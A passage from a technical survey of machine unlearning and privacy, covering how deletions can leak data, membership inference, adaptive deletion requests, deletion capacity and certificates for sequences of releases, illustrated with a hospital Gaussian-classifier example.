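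The attacker can also undo the deletion by submitting the recovered totals as a new addition. After the server deleted all ten MNIST classes one by one, accuracy was about 10% without the attack but stayed at 97% when the attacker restored each class.

The attack requires the full head after every update and a period with no other changes. The version that used real images resubmitted records the server already had, so rejecting duplicates would have blocked it. Quan and Montana also suggest checking who owns each record, grouping updates, publishing less of the head, or adding noise. The attack is unnecessary against a Gaussian classifier with a shared covariance, because its published parameters give the same totals directly, apart from the factor N, which can be found from two versions.

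### What a single released model leaks

An observer with only one model can still test whether a particular person was in the data. Homer and colleagues (2008) studied such tests on averages of genetic data. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, calculated how well the best possible test works on a published mean. They assume that the observer knows the population's true mean and spread but nobody else's record, and that the measurements are independent. Their leakage score for a record is t/n, where t is the record's squared Mahalanobis distance from the population mean and n is the number of records. Detecting the record is about as hard as telling apart two Gaussians whose centres are √(t/n) standard deviations apart.

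In the class of 1,000 records with 64 measurements, a typical record has t = 64 and a score of 0.064. An observer who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate detects it 8.2% of the time. A record twice as far from the mean has four times the score, and the observer detects it 12.7% of the time. In a class of 100, the detection rate for a typical record is about 20%. Records that move the mean most are therefore the easiest to detect, and they also need the most noise under a per-instance certificate.

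This protection lasts only as long as the observer doesn't know the other patients' records.

Knowing how the measurements are linked makes the tests stronger. *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release* (Oakley, Stites and colleagues, 2026) compares tests on published averages of yes/no attributes, using datasets with fewer records than attributes. Each test's score is the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. On a benchmark population with 15 linked attributes, a test that used the links scored 0.91, while the two usual tests, which ignore them, scored 0.85 and 0.82. On another population, observers who learned the links from only ten similar records did about as well as those who knew them exactly. All the tests got worse as the private dataset grew. A released Gaussian classifier with full covariances gives observers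 an estimate of these links along with its means.

Some observers can query a model but cannot see its parameters. *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh and colleagues, 2023) measures what such an observer can learn about a record by the statistical distance between the model's predictions when trained with and without it. Differential privacy bounds the largest such distance over all datasets, while this measure applies to one dataset and one query. The paper computes the distance by treating a neural network as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions for which the needed formulas are known. This took 40 minutes of GPU time, compared with 100 hours for retraining networks, and the results correlated well with the success of membership attacks on real networks.

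In their image experiments, predictions leaked the most information about a deleted record when the observer queried that record or something very close to it. An observer with access to the prediction distributions with and without the record can therefore search for the query where they differ most. The search usually ended on an image that looked like the deleted one.

The Gaussian classifier behaves differently because its scores are quadratic, so changes in the score can keep growing with distance. Removing the reading of 12 changes the ill score by about −10 at 12 and by about −90 at 20. An observer doesn't need to search for the best query if the hospital's service returns full scores. A classifier with ten measurements has 66 unknown coefficients per class, and 66 suitable queries recover them from these scores, so keeping the parameters secret gives no protection.

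### Patients who stay in the data

Deleting one person's record can also expose people who didn't ask for deletion. The median of the ill group's readings, 7, 8, 9 and 12, is 8.5. After the patient with 12 leaves, the median is 8. An observer who knows that a patient above the median left can work out that the two middle readings were 8 and 9. Both belong to patients who stayed, and the first median revealed only their average.

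*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen on a much larger scale, even for a task that is harmless without deletions. Suppose every record is a whole number from 1 to n. The task is to publish approximately how many values appear in the data a number of times that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. Adding or removing one record changes this count by at most 1, so a single release with a little noise is differentially private.

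Suppose the data contain one copy of each secret number, plus an attacker's 3n copies of every possible number. For n = 4, the attacker has 12 copies each of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the secret numbers are 2 and 3. To find out how many secret numbers are in the group {1, 2}, the attacker asks the owner to delete two copies of 1 and two copies of 2. The counts become 10, 11, 13 and 12, with remainders 1, 2, 1 and 0, so the answer is 1. Deleting one more copy each of 1 and 2 makes the attacker's number of copies of each a multiple of 3 again, and the attacker can ask about another group.

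The attacker has enough copies to ask n such questions. Dwork and Yekhanin showed earlier that the answers to n well-chosen questions reveal almost the whole secret set, unless their errors are of order √n. Noise that makes each release private by itself is much smaller than that. If the answers stay accurate after each deletion, as they would under retraining with private noise, the attacker therefore learns almost the whole set.

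This attacker needs 3n² records. Cohen and colleagues reduce the number by changing the task, adding marker records to the data whose number determines which batch of questions the owner must answer. Deleting a few markers at a time makes the owner answer every batch. The number of records the attacker controls must then grow with n, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. In this result δ shrinks only slowly as n grows, which is a weaker form of privacy than usual. With a smaller δ the attacker needs more records, in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε².

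Cohen and colleagues also attack k-means clustering, a common method that groups points around centres. When a deletion makes one point switch clusters, an attacker who knows the cluster sizes can calculate that point from the old and new centres. In simulations, this happened several times over a sequence of deletions.

Exact subtraction from a Gaussian classifier doesn't expose the remaining patients in this way. If the total number of records is public, anyone with the old parameters and the deleted record can calculate the new parameters, so the new model reveals nothing more about the remaining patients. This is no longer true if the hospital recomputes something more complicated after each deletion, such as a set of clusters or the choice of which measurements to use.

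### Definitions that ask for more than retraining

Cohen and colleagues find existing definitions of unlearning either too weak or too strict. Definitions that retraining satisfies, including those of Ginart, Guo, Sekhari and their colleagues, allow the reconstruction attack. Stricter definitions rule out useful services. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, for example, require that everything other people see look as if the deleted person had never taken part. Under that rule, a hospital could not publish an exact total, and a website could not let users post public messages and remove them later.

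Checking each release separately can also miss what the releases reveal together. Suppose the hospital's first release is a random whole number z from 0 to 99. After the deletion it releases z + 12, starting again from 0 if the sum passes 99. Neither number alone reveals anything about the deleted reading, but an observer who sees both can subtract the first from the second, adding 100 if the result is negative, to recover the reading, 12.

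Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects only the people who stay. It requires that someone with the first release and the deleted records could have produced convincing versions of all later releases without further access to the data. The definition permits exact totals and public message boards. It does not limit what the first release reveals, or what deletion reveals about the person who leaves. Cohen and colleagues accept the risk to people who leave because they think people should be able to make an informed decision to delete their data anyway.

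They also give a method for meeting the definition. The owner publishes sufficient statistics once with differentially private noise, then subtracts each deleted record exactly. The remaining patients keep the privacy guarantee of the single noisy release, and the noise in the totals doesn't grow with the number of deletions. For a Gaussian classifier, this means adding noise to the clipped totals before any deletion request arrives. A deleted patient gets no protection against an observer who has both versions, because both totals contain the same noise, which cancels when the observer subtracts one from the other.

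### What differential privacy limits, and at what price

Differential privacy limits all these leaks if it covers every release. In the class of 1,000 records, the noise for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 keeps detection at or below 7.5% for an observer who accepts 5% false alarms, even if the record is the most unusual that clipping allows and the observer knows everyone else's data. For an observer who knows only the population, the noise lowers detection of a typical record from 8.2% to 5.4%. It also lowers accuracy by five percentage points, as calculated earlier.

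If the hospital published a second private mean after the deletion, the limit for the patient who left would stay at 7.5%, because the second mean doesn't depend on her record. The limit for someone who stayed would rise to 8.8%, and to 66% after 100 such releases. Protecting the remaining patients therefore requires more noise or fewer releases.

Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, argue that privacy and matching retraining are separate requirements and that an owner should meet both. They require the whole sequence of releases to be differentially private, and all later answers to have the same distribution once two histories leave the same surviving data. Dwork and colleagues' tree mechanism already does both for running totals. It assigns a fixed random noise term to each of a set of time intervals and adds to every total the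 terms for the intervals that make up the time so far. For 1,024 releases, each total contains at most 11 noise terms. The ε of the whole sequence is at most 22 times the ε of one term, whereas adding up ε over separate releases would give 1,024 times.

The totals behind a Gaussian classifier are of this kind, so the method applies to them once the hospital clips the records. Kaplan and colleagues prove that, for such totals, the requirement to match the surviving data does not increase the error's order of magnitude. Privacy does increase it, because the error of a private running count grows at least as fast as (log T)^1.5 over T releases. For counting distinct values, however, meeting both requirements can be much less accurate than meeting the privacy requirement alone.

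### Observers who see only one model

Defenders of matching retraining reply that many observers never see the model both before and after a deletion. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) considers only an attacker with access to the model after deletion. It excludes anything the attacker learned earlier, and notes that most certified and exact methods, including retraining, do the same. Exact subtraction protects the deleted patient from this attacker better than differential privacy does, because a differentially private model left unchanged still depends slightly on her reading.

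How often this reply applies depends on who keeps old models. *TRACE* (2026), which reconstructs deleted text from two versions of a language model, points out that companies often keep old versions to audit or restore them. A hospital that has distributed copies of its classifier can't rely on the reply either. The reply is much stronger if the hospital has only ever kept the classifier on its own servers and deletes the old version.

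In *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) argue that even the retraining standard assumes too powerful an attacker, one who knows all the remaining records and could rerun the training. They give the example of an owner who trains on a random sample of the data and discards the rest. When someone in the sample asks for deletion, the owner retrains on what is left of the sample. This fails the retraining standard, because retraining from scratch would have drawn a new full-size sample, but neither the model nor the stored data contains anything about the deleted person.

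Their definition therefore compares everything the system stores after deletion with what it would store if it had trained on a subset S′ of the dataset with the deleted records removed. The owner must fix S′ before any deletion request arrives. If S′ is the whole dataset and the system stores only the model, this is the usual definition. The new definition is stricter in one respect, because it also covers stored data and intermediate results.

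Lu and colleagues use it to build a linear classifier that keeps a record only if its measurements point in a direction that earlier kept records have not covered well. Deleting a record outside the kept set requires no update, and deleting one inside it requires only a simple subtraction. With a million records of ten measurements each and a middling setting, the owner would keep about 138,000 records, ignoring constants. An earlier theorem shows that exact unlearning of linear classifiers under the usual definition can require storing the whole dataset. The Gaussian classifier avoids this because its totals are enough to unlearn a record.

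The definition covers only what the system holds after the deletion, so it does not protect against an outsider who kept the old classifier.

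## Many deletions, and requests made after seeing the model

The certificates described so far mostly cover a single deletion request. A guarantee that holds for one patient can fail when a hospital receives hundreds of requests over the life of a classifier, or when patients ask for deletion because of what a released model revealed about them.

### Group privacy

Suppose the hospital trains with differential privacy and answers every request by leaving the model unchanged. After k patients have left, the retraining reference is a model trained without any of them. Removing the patients one at a time gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, Dₖ, each one record smaller than the last. The (ε, δ) inequality holds for every neighbouring pair, and applying it k times gives

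P(A(D₀) ∈ W) ≤ e^(kε) · P(A(Dₖ) ∈ W) + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

A differential privacy guarantee for one deletion also gives a weaker guarantee for several, a property called group privacy. Starting from ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, ten deletions weaken the guarantee to ε = 10 and δ = 0.13. At thirteen, δ exceeds 1 and the guarantee becomes meaningless. Huang and Canonne prove the same rule for lazy procedures that store no extra statistics and process k requests one after another.

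Gaussian noise gives a stronger guarantee for groups than the general rule does. Removing k records moves a clipped mean at most k times as far as removing one, so the μ of Gaussian differential privacy grows to kμ. The table applies this to the class of 1,000 records with 64 measurements. The middle column gives the highest rate at which an observer who accepts 5% false alarms can detect that the whole group, rather than none of it, was in the data. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy if the hospital instead adds enough noise to protect the whole group at ε = 1.

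| Patients who leave | Detection limit, noise set for one patient | Accuracy, noise set for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 88% |
| 2 | 11% | 79% |
| 5 | 27% | 63% |
| 10 | 66% | 55% |

### Deletion capacity

Sekhari and colleagues define deletion capacity as the largest number of records m that an owner can delete while keeping the expected loss on new cases within α of the best possible, no matter which m records are deleted.

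For a class mean under differential privacy, the capacity follows from the noise. Hiding m records takes noise whose length is proportional to m·√(d·log(1/δ))/(nε), and the excess loss grows with the square of that length. Keeping it within α therefore allows

m ≈ nε√α / √(d·log(1/δ)),

up to a constant. Huang and Canonne prove that an owner who relies on differential privacy alone cannot improve on this order for strongly convex losses in general. For losses that are only convex, α replaces √α.

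An owner who uses the deleted records in the update can remove more of them. Sekhari and colleagues combine a Newton update with stored statistics whose size doesn't depend on n, and the deletion capacity of their method falls with the fourth root of d instead of the square root. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* removes the dependence on d. Its method continues training on the retained data and then adds noise. This gives a capacity of order n√α, and no method can do better in general.

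The table applies the rates in that paper to a million records, with α = 0.01 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. (The paper defines ε through Rényi divergence.)

| Parameters | Private model left unchanged | Newton update | Further training on retained data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,500 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 3,200 | 100,000 |

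The Newton figures are guaranteed minimums, so the first row doesn't show that the update does worse than differential privacy in small models. The advantage of using the deleted records is clear only when there are many parameters.

An owner who has only the model and the deleted records may be unable to carry out the deletion. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that different datasets can produce the same model and still require different results after deletion. For example, if the model is a median, the readings 7, 8, 9 and 12 give 8.5, and so do 3, 5, 12 and 12. Deleting a 12 should give 8 in the first case and 5 in the second, but the owner can't tell which is correct from the 8.5 and the deleted 12 alone.

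The Gaussian classifier avoids this problem, because its parameters and the total number of records determine the sufficient statistics that subtraction needs. Subtraction adds no noise, so the number of parameters doesn't limit how many records the hospital can delete.

Exact deletion can still make the classifier less accurate on new patients. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of estimating the average of fair coin flips when only 1s are deleted. With 500 ones among 1,000 flips, deleting 100 ones lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.44, which is correct for the retained data but a worse estimate of the coin's true average. In a Gaussian class with one measurement, losing the 10% of patients with the highest readings would lower the mean by about 0.2 standard deviations and the variance by 29%. Retraining would give the same result. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that for some problems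 no method can delete more than a certain fraction of the data without exceeding the margin.

### Atypical records

The capacity of order n√α holds when the deleted records come from the same population as future cases. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* also studies records that do not, such as corrupted entries or data from a very different source. Further training has to cover the distance from the old minimum to the new one, and deleting a single extreme record can make that distance larger than the distance retraining from scratch would cover.

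Suppose someone enters a record a million units from the origin in the class of 1,000, whose true mean lies 15 units from the origin. The record moves the class mean by about 1,000 units. Once the record is deleted, gradient descent has much further to go from the existing mean than from zero. Earlier work by Marchant and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant records to exploit this kind of weakness and force an owner to retrain repeatedly.

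The paper's remedy is to train with a robust form of gradient descent, so that the model is a good starting point whichever records are later deleted. The method can then certify the deletion of a constant fraction of the dataset in nearly linear time. Subtracting a record from a Gaussian classifier takes the same number of operations whether the record is typical or a million units away. But the unclipped class mean is useless until somebody asks for the distant record to be deleted.

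### Requests prompted by a released model

Most deletion proofs assume that people decide whether to request deletion without regard to the model. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) point out that people may request deletion because of what a model reveals. For example, if researchers publish an attack that identifies members of some group in the training data, many members of that group may ask for deletion. Requests that depend on earlier releases are called adaptive.

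Gupta and colleagues show how adaptive deletion requests break SISA, the method that splits the data into parts and trains a model on each. Their dataset contains two copies of every record, and the owner assigns the copies to three parts at random. Each part's model gives the right label for records it was trained on and a dummy answer for all others, and the combined model outputs the majority answer. A record therefore gets the right label only if its copies landed in different parts, which happens about two-thirds of the time.

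Suppose that everyone whose record gets the right label asks for deletion. Every remaining record has both copies in one part, so the ensemble gets all of them wrong. Retraining would reassign the copies to parts, and the new ensemble would get about two-thirds of the records right. The two outcomes are easy to tell apart, even though SISA matches retraining exactly when requests don't depend on the model.

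The failure occurs because the proof for SISA assumes that the random assignment is independent of the requests, but the released predictions reveal the assignment and the requests then depend on it. Gupta and colleagues propose publishing only outputs that are differentially private with respect to the algorithm's random choices, rather than the training data. The requests are computed from those outputs, so by post-processing they also reveal little about the random choices. Given the requests, the choices then have nearly the same distribution as before, and the guarantee for independent requests carries over with slightly weaker parameters.

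Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in the theorem are too large for most realistic settings. In their experiments, though, modest noise during training was enough to defeat an attack on SISA, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. They ran the attack on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST by guessing which part each image belonged to and deleting the images from half of the parts.

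Gupta and colleagues note that deterministic methods, and methods that draw their random numbers after the request arrives, don't have this problem. Subtraction from exact totals is deterministic, so the Gaussian classifier matches retraining no matter how patients decide whether to leave.

Cohen and colleagues protect the remaining patients by adding noise to the totals only once and subtracting deleted readings from them, but the result can differ from retraining when a patient's request depends on the published average. Suppose the hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 to the ill group's total of 36 and publishes the noisy total divided by 4. The patient with the reading of 12 leaves only if the published average is above 10, which requires noise above 4. After subtracting 12, the hospital holds 24 plus that same noise, so the new total is always above 28. Retraining with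 fresh noise would give a total above 28 only 42% of the time. Adding fresh noise for every release would restore the match, but it would also weaken the privacy of the patients who stay.

### Why matching retraining may not be enough

Chourasia and Shah (2023) make a stronger objection in *Forget Unlearning*. They argue that adaptive requests can expose a deleted record even if the owner retrains perfectly and the observer never sees the old model.

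In their example, the model is a sum. The data are either −2, −1 and 2, which add up to −1, or −2, 1 and 2, which add up to 1. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative value leaves; otherwise everyone with a positive value leaves. The remaining data sum to 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. An observer who knows how people react can therefore tell whether the middle record was −1 or 1, even though that record was deleted in both cases.

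The same thing can happen to the hospital's class means. Suppose the ill group has readings of 7, 8, 9 and either 12 or 4, so the published average is 9 or 7. The fourth patient requests deletion. The patient with the reading of 7 does too if the average was above 8, and the patient with the reading of 9 does if it was below 8. The hospital subtracts both records exactly and publishes 8.5 or 7.5. An observer who knows the readings of 7, 8 and 9 and sees only the final average can infer the fourth reading, even though the subtraction has ε = δ = 0.

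This attack requires the observer to know how the model affects other people's decisions. That is a strong assumption for a million patients with many reasons to leave, but a weaker one for a small class whose members know one another.

Chourasia and Shah therefore replace the retraining reference. They require the released model to be nearly indistinguishable from the output of some process that never had the deleted record and never received requests influenced by it. They also prohibit hidden stored data that still depend on deleted records. They prove that a procedure can pass the usual test on each release and still reveal a deleted record completely over many later ones, by leaking a little from its hidden state each time. Exact totals satisfy the prohibition on hidden data, since subtracting a record's contribution leaves nothing from that record.

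The remaining leak passes through the people who react to the model, so Chourasia and Shah limit it by making each release differentially private for the records still in the data. They prove that some such privacy is necessary. If a release reveals whether a certain record is present, somebody else's request can depend on the answer and preserve it after the record has gone. If deletion has privacy parameter ε_dd for independent requests and each release has parameter ε_dp for the remaining records, then requests based on p earlier releases have a guarantee of

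ε_dd + p·ε_dp,

with every ε defined through Rényi divergence. For ε_dd = 0.1, ε_dp = 0.05 and ten earlier releases, the total is 0.6.

Differential privacy required noise with a standard deviation of 16 for the four-patient average. With that much noise in the hospital's example, the published average would be above 8 about 52.5% of the time if the fourth patient's reading was 12, and 47.5% of the time if it was 4. The other patients' decisions would then reveal almost nothing about her reading.

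Chourasia and Shah do not recommend relying on differential privacy alone, because it protects a deleted record no more than a remaining one. Their algorithm trains with noisy gradient descent and runs extra noisy steps after each deletion. For a smooth convex loss with a penalty, strengthening the guarantee from ε_dp to ε_dd takes 4κ·log(ε_dp/ε_dd) steps, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. At κ = 50, strengthening the guarantee for deleted records tenfold takes about 460 steps, regardless of how many records are deleted at once. Deleting many records at once can require more steps to keep the model accurate.

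### Certifying a sequence of releases

If the hospital publishes a new model after every deletion, an observer can combine the models, and 100 releases at μ = 0.3 are equivalent to one at μ = 3. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, certify the whole sequence at once, even when deletion requests depend on earlier releases.

Their method takes one Newton step from the original model for each set of deletions and adds noise to hide the remaining error. After m deletions, that error is at most about c·m², where c depends on the data and shrinks roughly as 1/n². If the owner draws independent noise for each release, the variance must scale with the sum of the squared errors, about c²M⁵/5 after M deletions made one at a time. For a single release after all M deletions, it would scale with only c²M⁴. Independent noise therefore needs about M/5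 times the variance, or 20 times for 100 deletions.

Kuang and Xia avoid most of this extra noise with a random walk, in which the owner keeps the noise from the previous release and adds a little more. An observer who has the previous release then learns only from the change in the error, which is at most about 2cm at the mth deletion. These bounds sum to about cM² over M deletions, so the final noise variance is about c²M⁴, nearly the same as for a single release.

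They tested independent noise and random-walk noise with logistic regression on simulated data. As the dataset grew from 2,000 to 128,000 records and the number of deletions from 46 to 1,974, the largest error in a sequence rose overall with independent noise and fell with the random walk. The random walk also gave smaller errors on 24,000 credit card records with 16 deletions. Their theory covers smooth convex losses with a fixed number of parameters. An owner who reaches the planned maximum number of deletions has to retrain.

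For a Gaussian classifier, subtraction gives exactly the retrained model, so it meets this certificate without noise for any number of releases. But the certificate compares the releases with a sequence of exactly retrained models, and that sequence exposes deleted records to anyone who compares successive versions. The certificate also allows the leak that Chourasia and Shah describe.

### Independent and dependent requests

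Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, argue that the noise or computation has to grow with each request if the model is compared with the usual reference, a model retrained without any of the patients who have left. They instead compare it with a run in which only the current group was absent from the data from the start, and the owner processed all earlier requests as before.

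Under this comparison, a differentially private model that the hospital leaves unchanged keeps its guarantee for each patient, however many unrelated patients leave. In the class of 1,000, after twenty patients leave, an observer who accepts 5% false alarms could detect any given one of them at most 7.5% of the time, but could detect the twenty as a group up to 99% of the time. The individual certificates therefore don't combine into a guarantee that the model is hard to distinguish from one retrained without all twenty.

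Benarroch and colleagues also give a method that takes a fixed number of noisy gradient steps after each request. They tested it on handwritten digits from 2,480 people. Each of 100 requests deleted all of one person's images (up to 134). The table gives average test accuracy at ε = 0.5.

| Method | Steps per request | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | 200 | 88.3% |
| Noisy steps on retained data | 51 | 87.4% |
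| Noisy steps on retained data | 5 | 81.0% |
| Differential privacy, at most 34 images per person | 0 | 79.6% |
| Differential privacy, noise set for the largest person | 0 | 76.6% |

The guarantee requires the owner to withdraw the old model after each release, and it holds only if requests are independent. Benarroch and colleagues tested the case where they are not. They ran the whole procedure 1,024 times with a target person's data and 1,024 times without it. The target was a worst case, 16 copies of one image with the wrong label. They then measured how well an attacker who knew everyone else's data could tell from the final model whether the target's data had been included. The certificate limited the attacker to μ = 0.30.

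When one request deleted all 16 copies, the attack reached a μ of 0.15, within the limit. When the owner split the deletion into separately certified requests, μ reached 0.36 for two requests, 0.56 for four and 0.91 for eight. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, eight requests raise the detection rate to about 23%, compared with the certified maximum of 9%. The person did not have the stated protection, even though each request had a valid certificate. For an ordinary person in the dataset, the measured μ never exceeded 0.14 however many requests the owner used, because real images had much less influence than the certificate allowed for.

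The remedy is to treat dependent requests as one group, even when they arrive at different times. Benarroch and colleagues derive how much noise this requires. If all requests in a long sequence belong to one group, the noise's standard deviation eventually has to be about 11 times larger with 5 steps per request, but only about 1.6 times larger with 51.

With exact subtraction, the hospital can match the retrained classifier without knowing which requests belong together, because deleting a patient's eight readings one at a time leaves the same totals as deleting them all at once. If the hospital relies on noise, it needs to know which requests belong together. It can easily group one patient's readings, but it may never learn that several patients left because a relative did.
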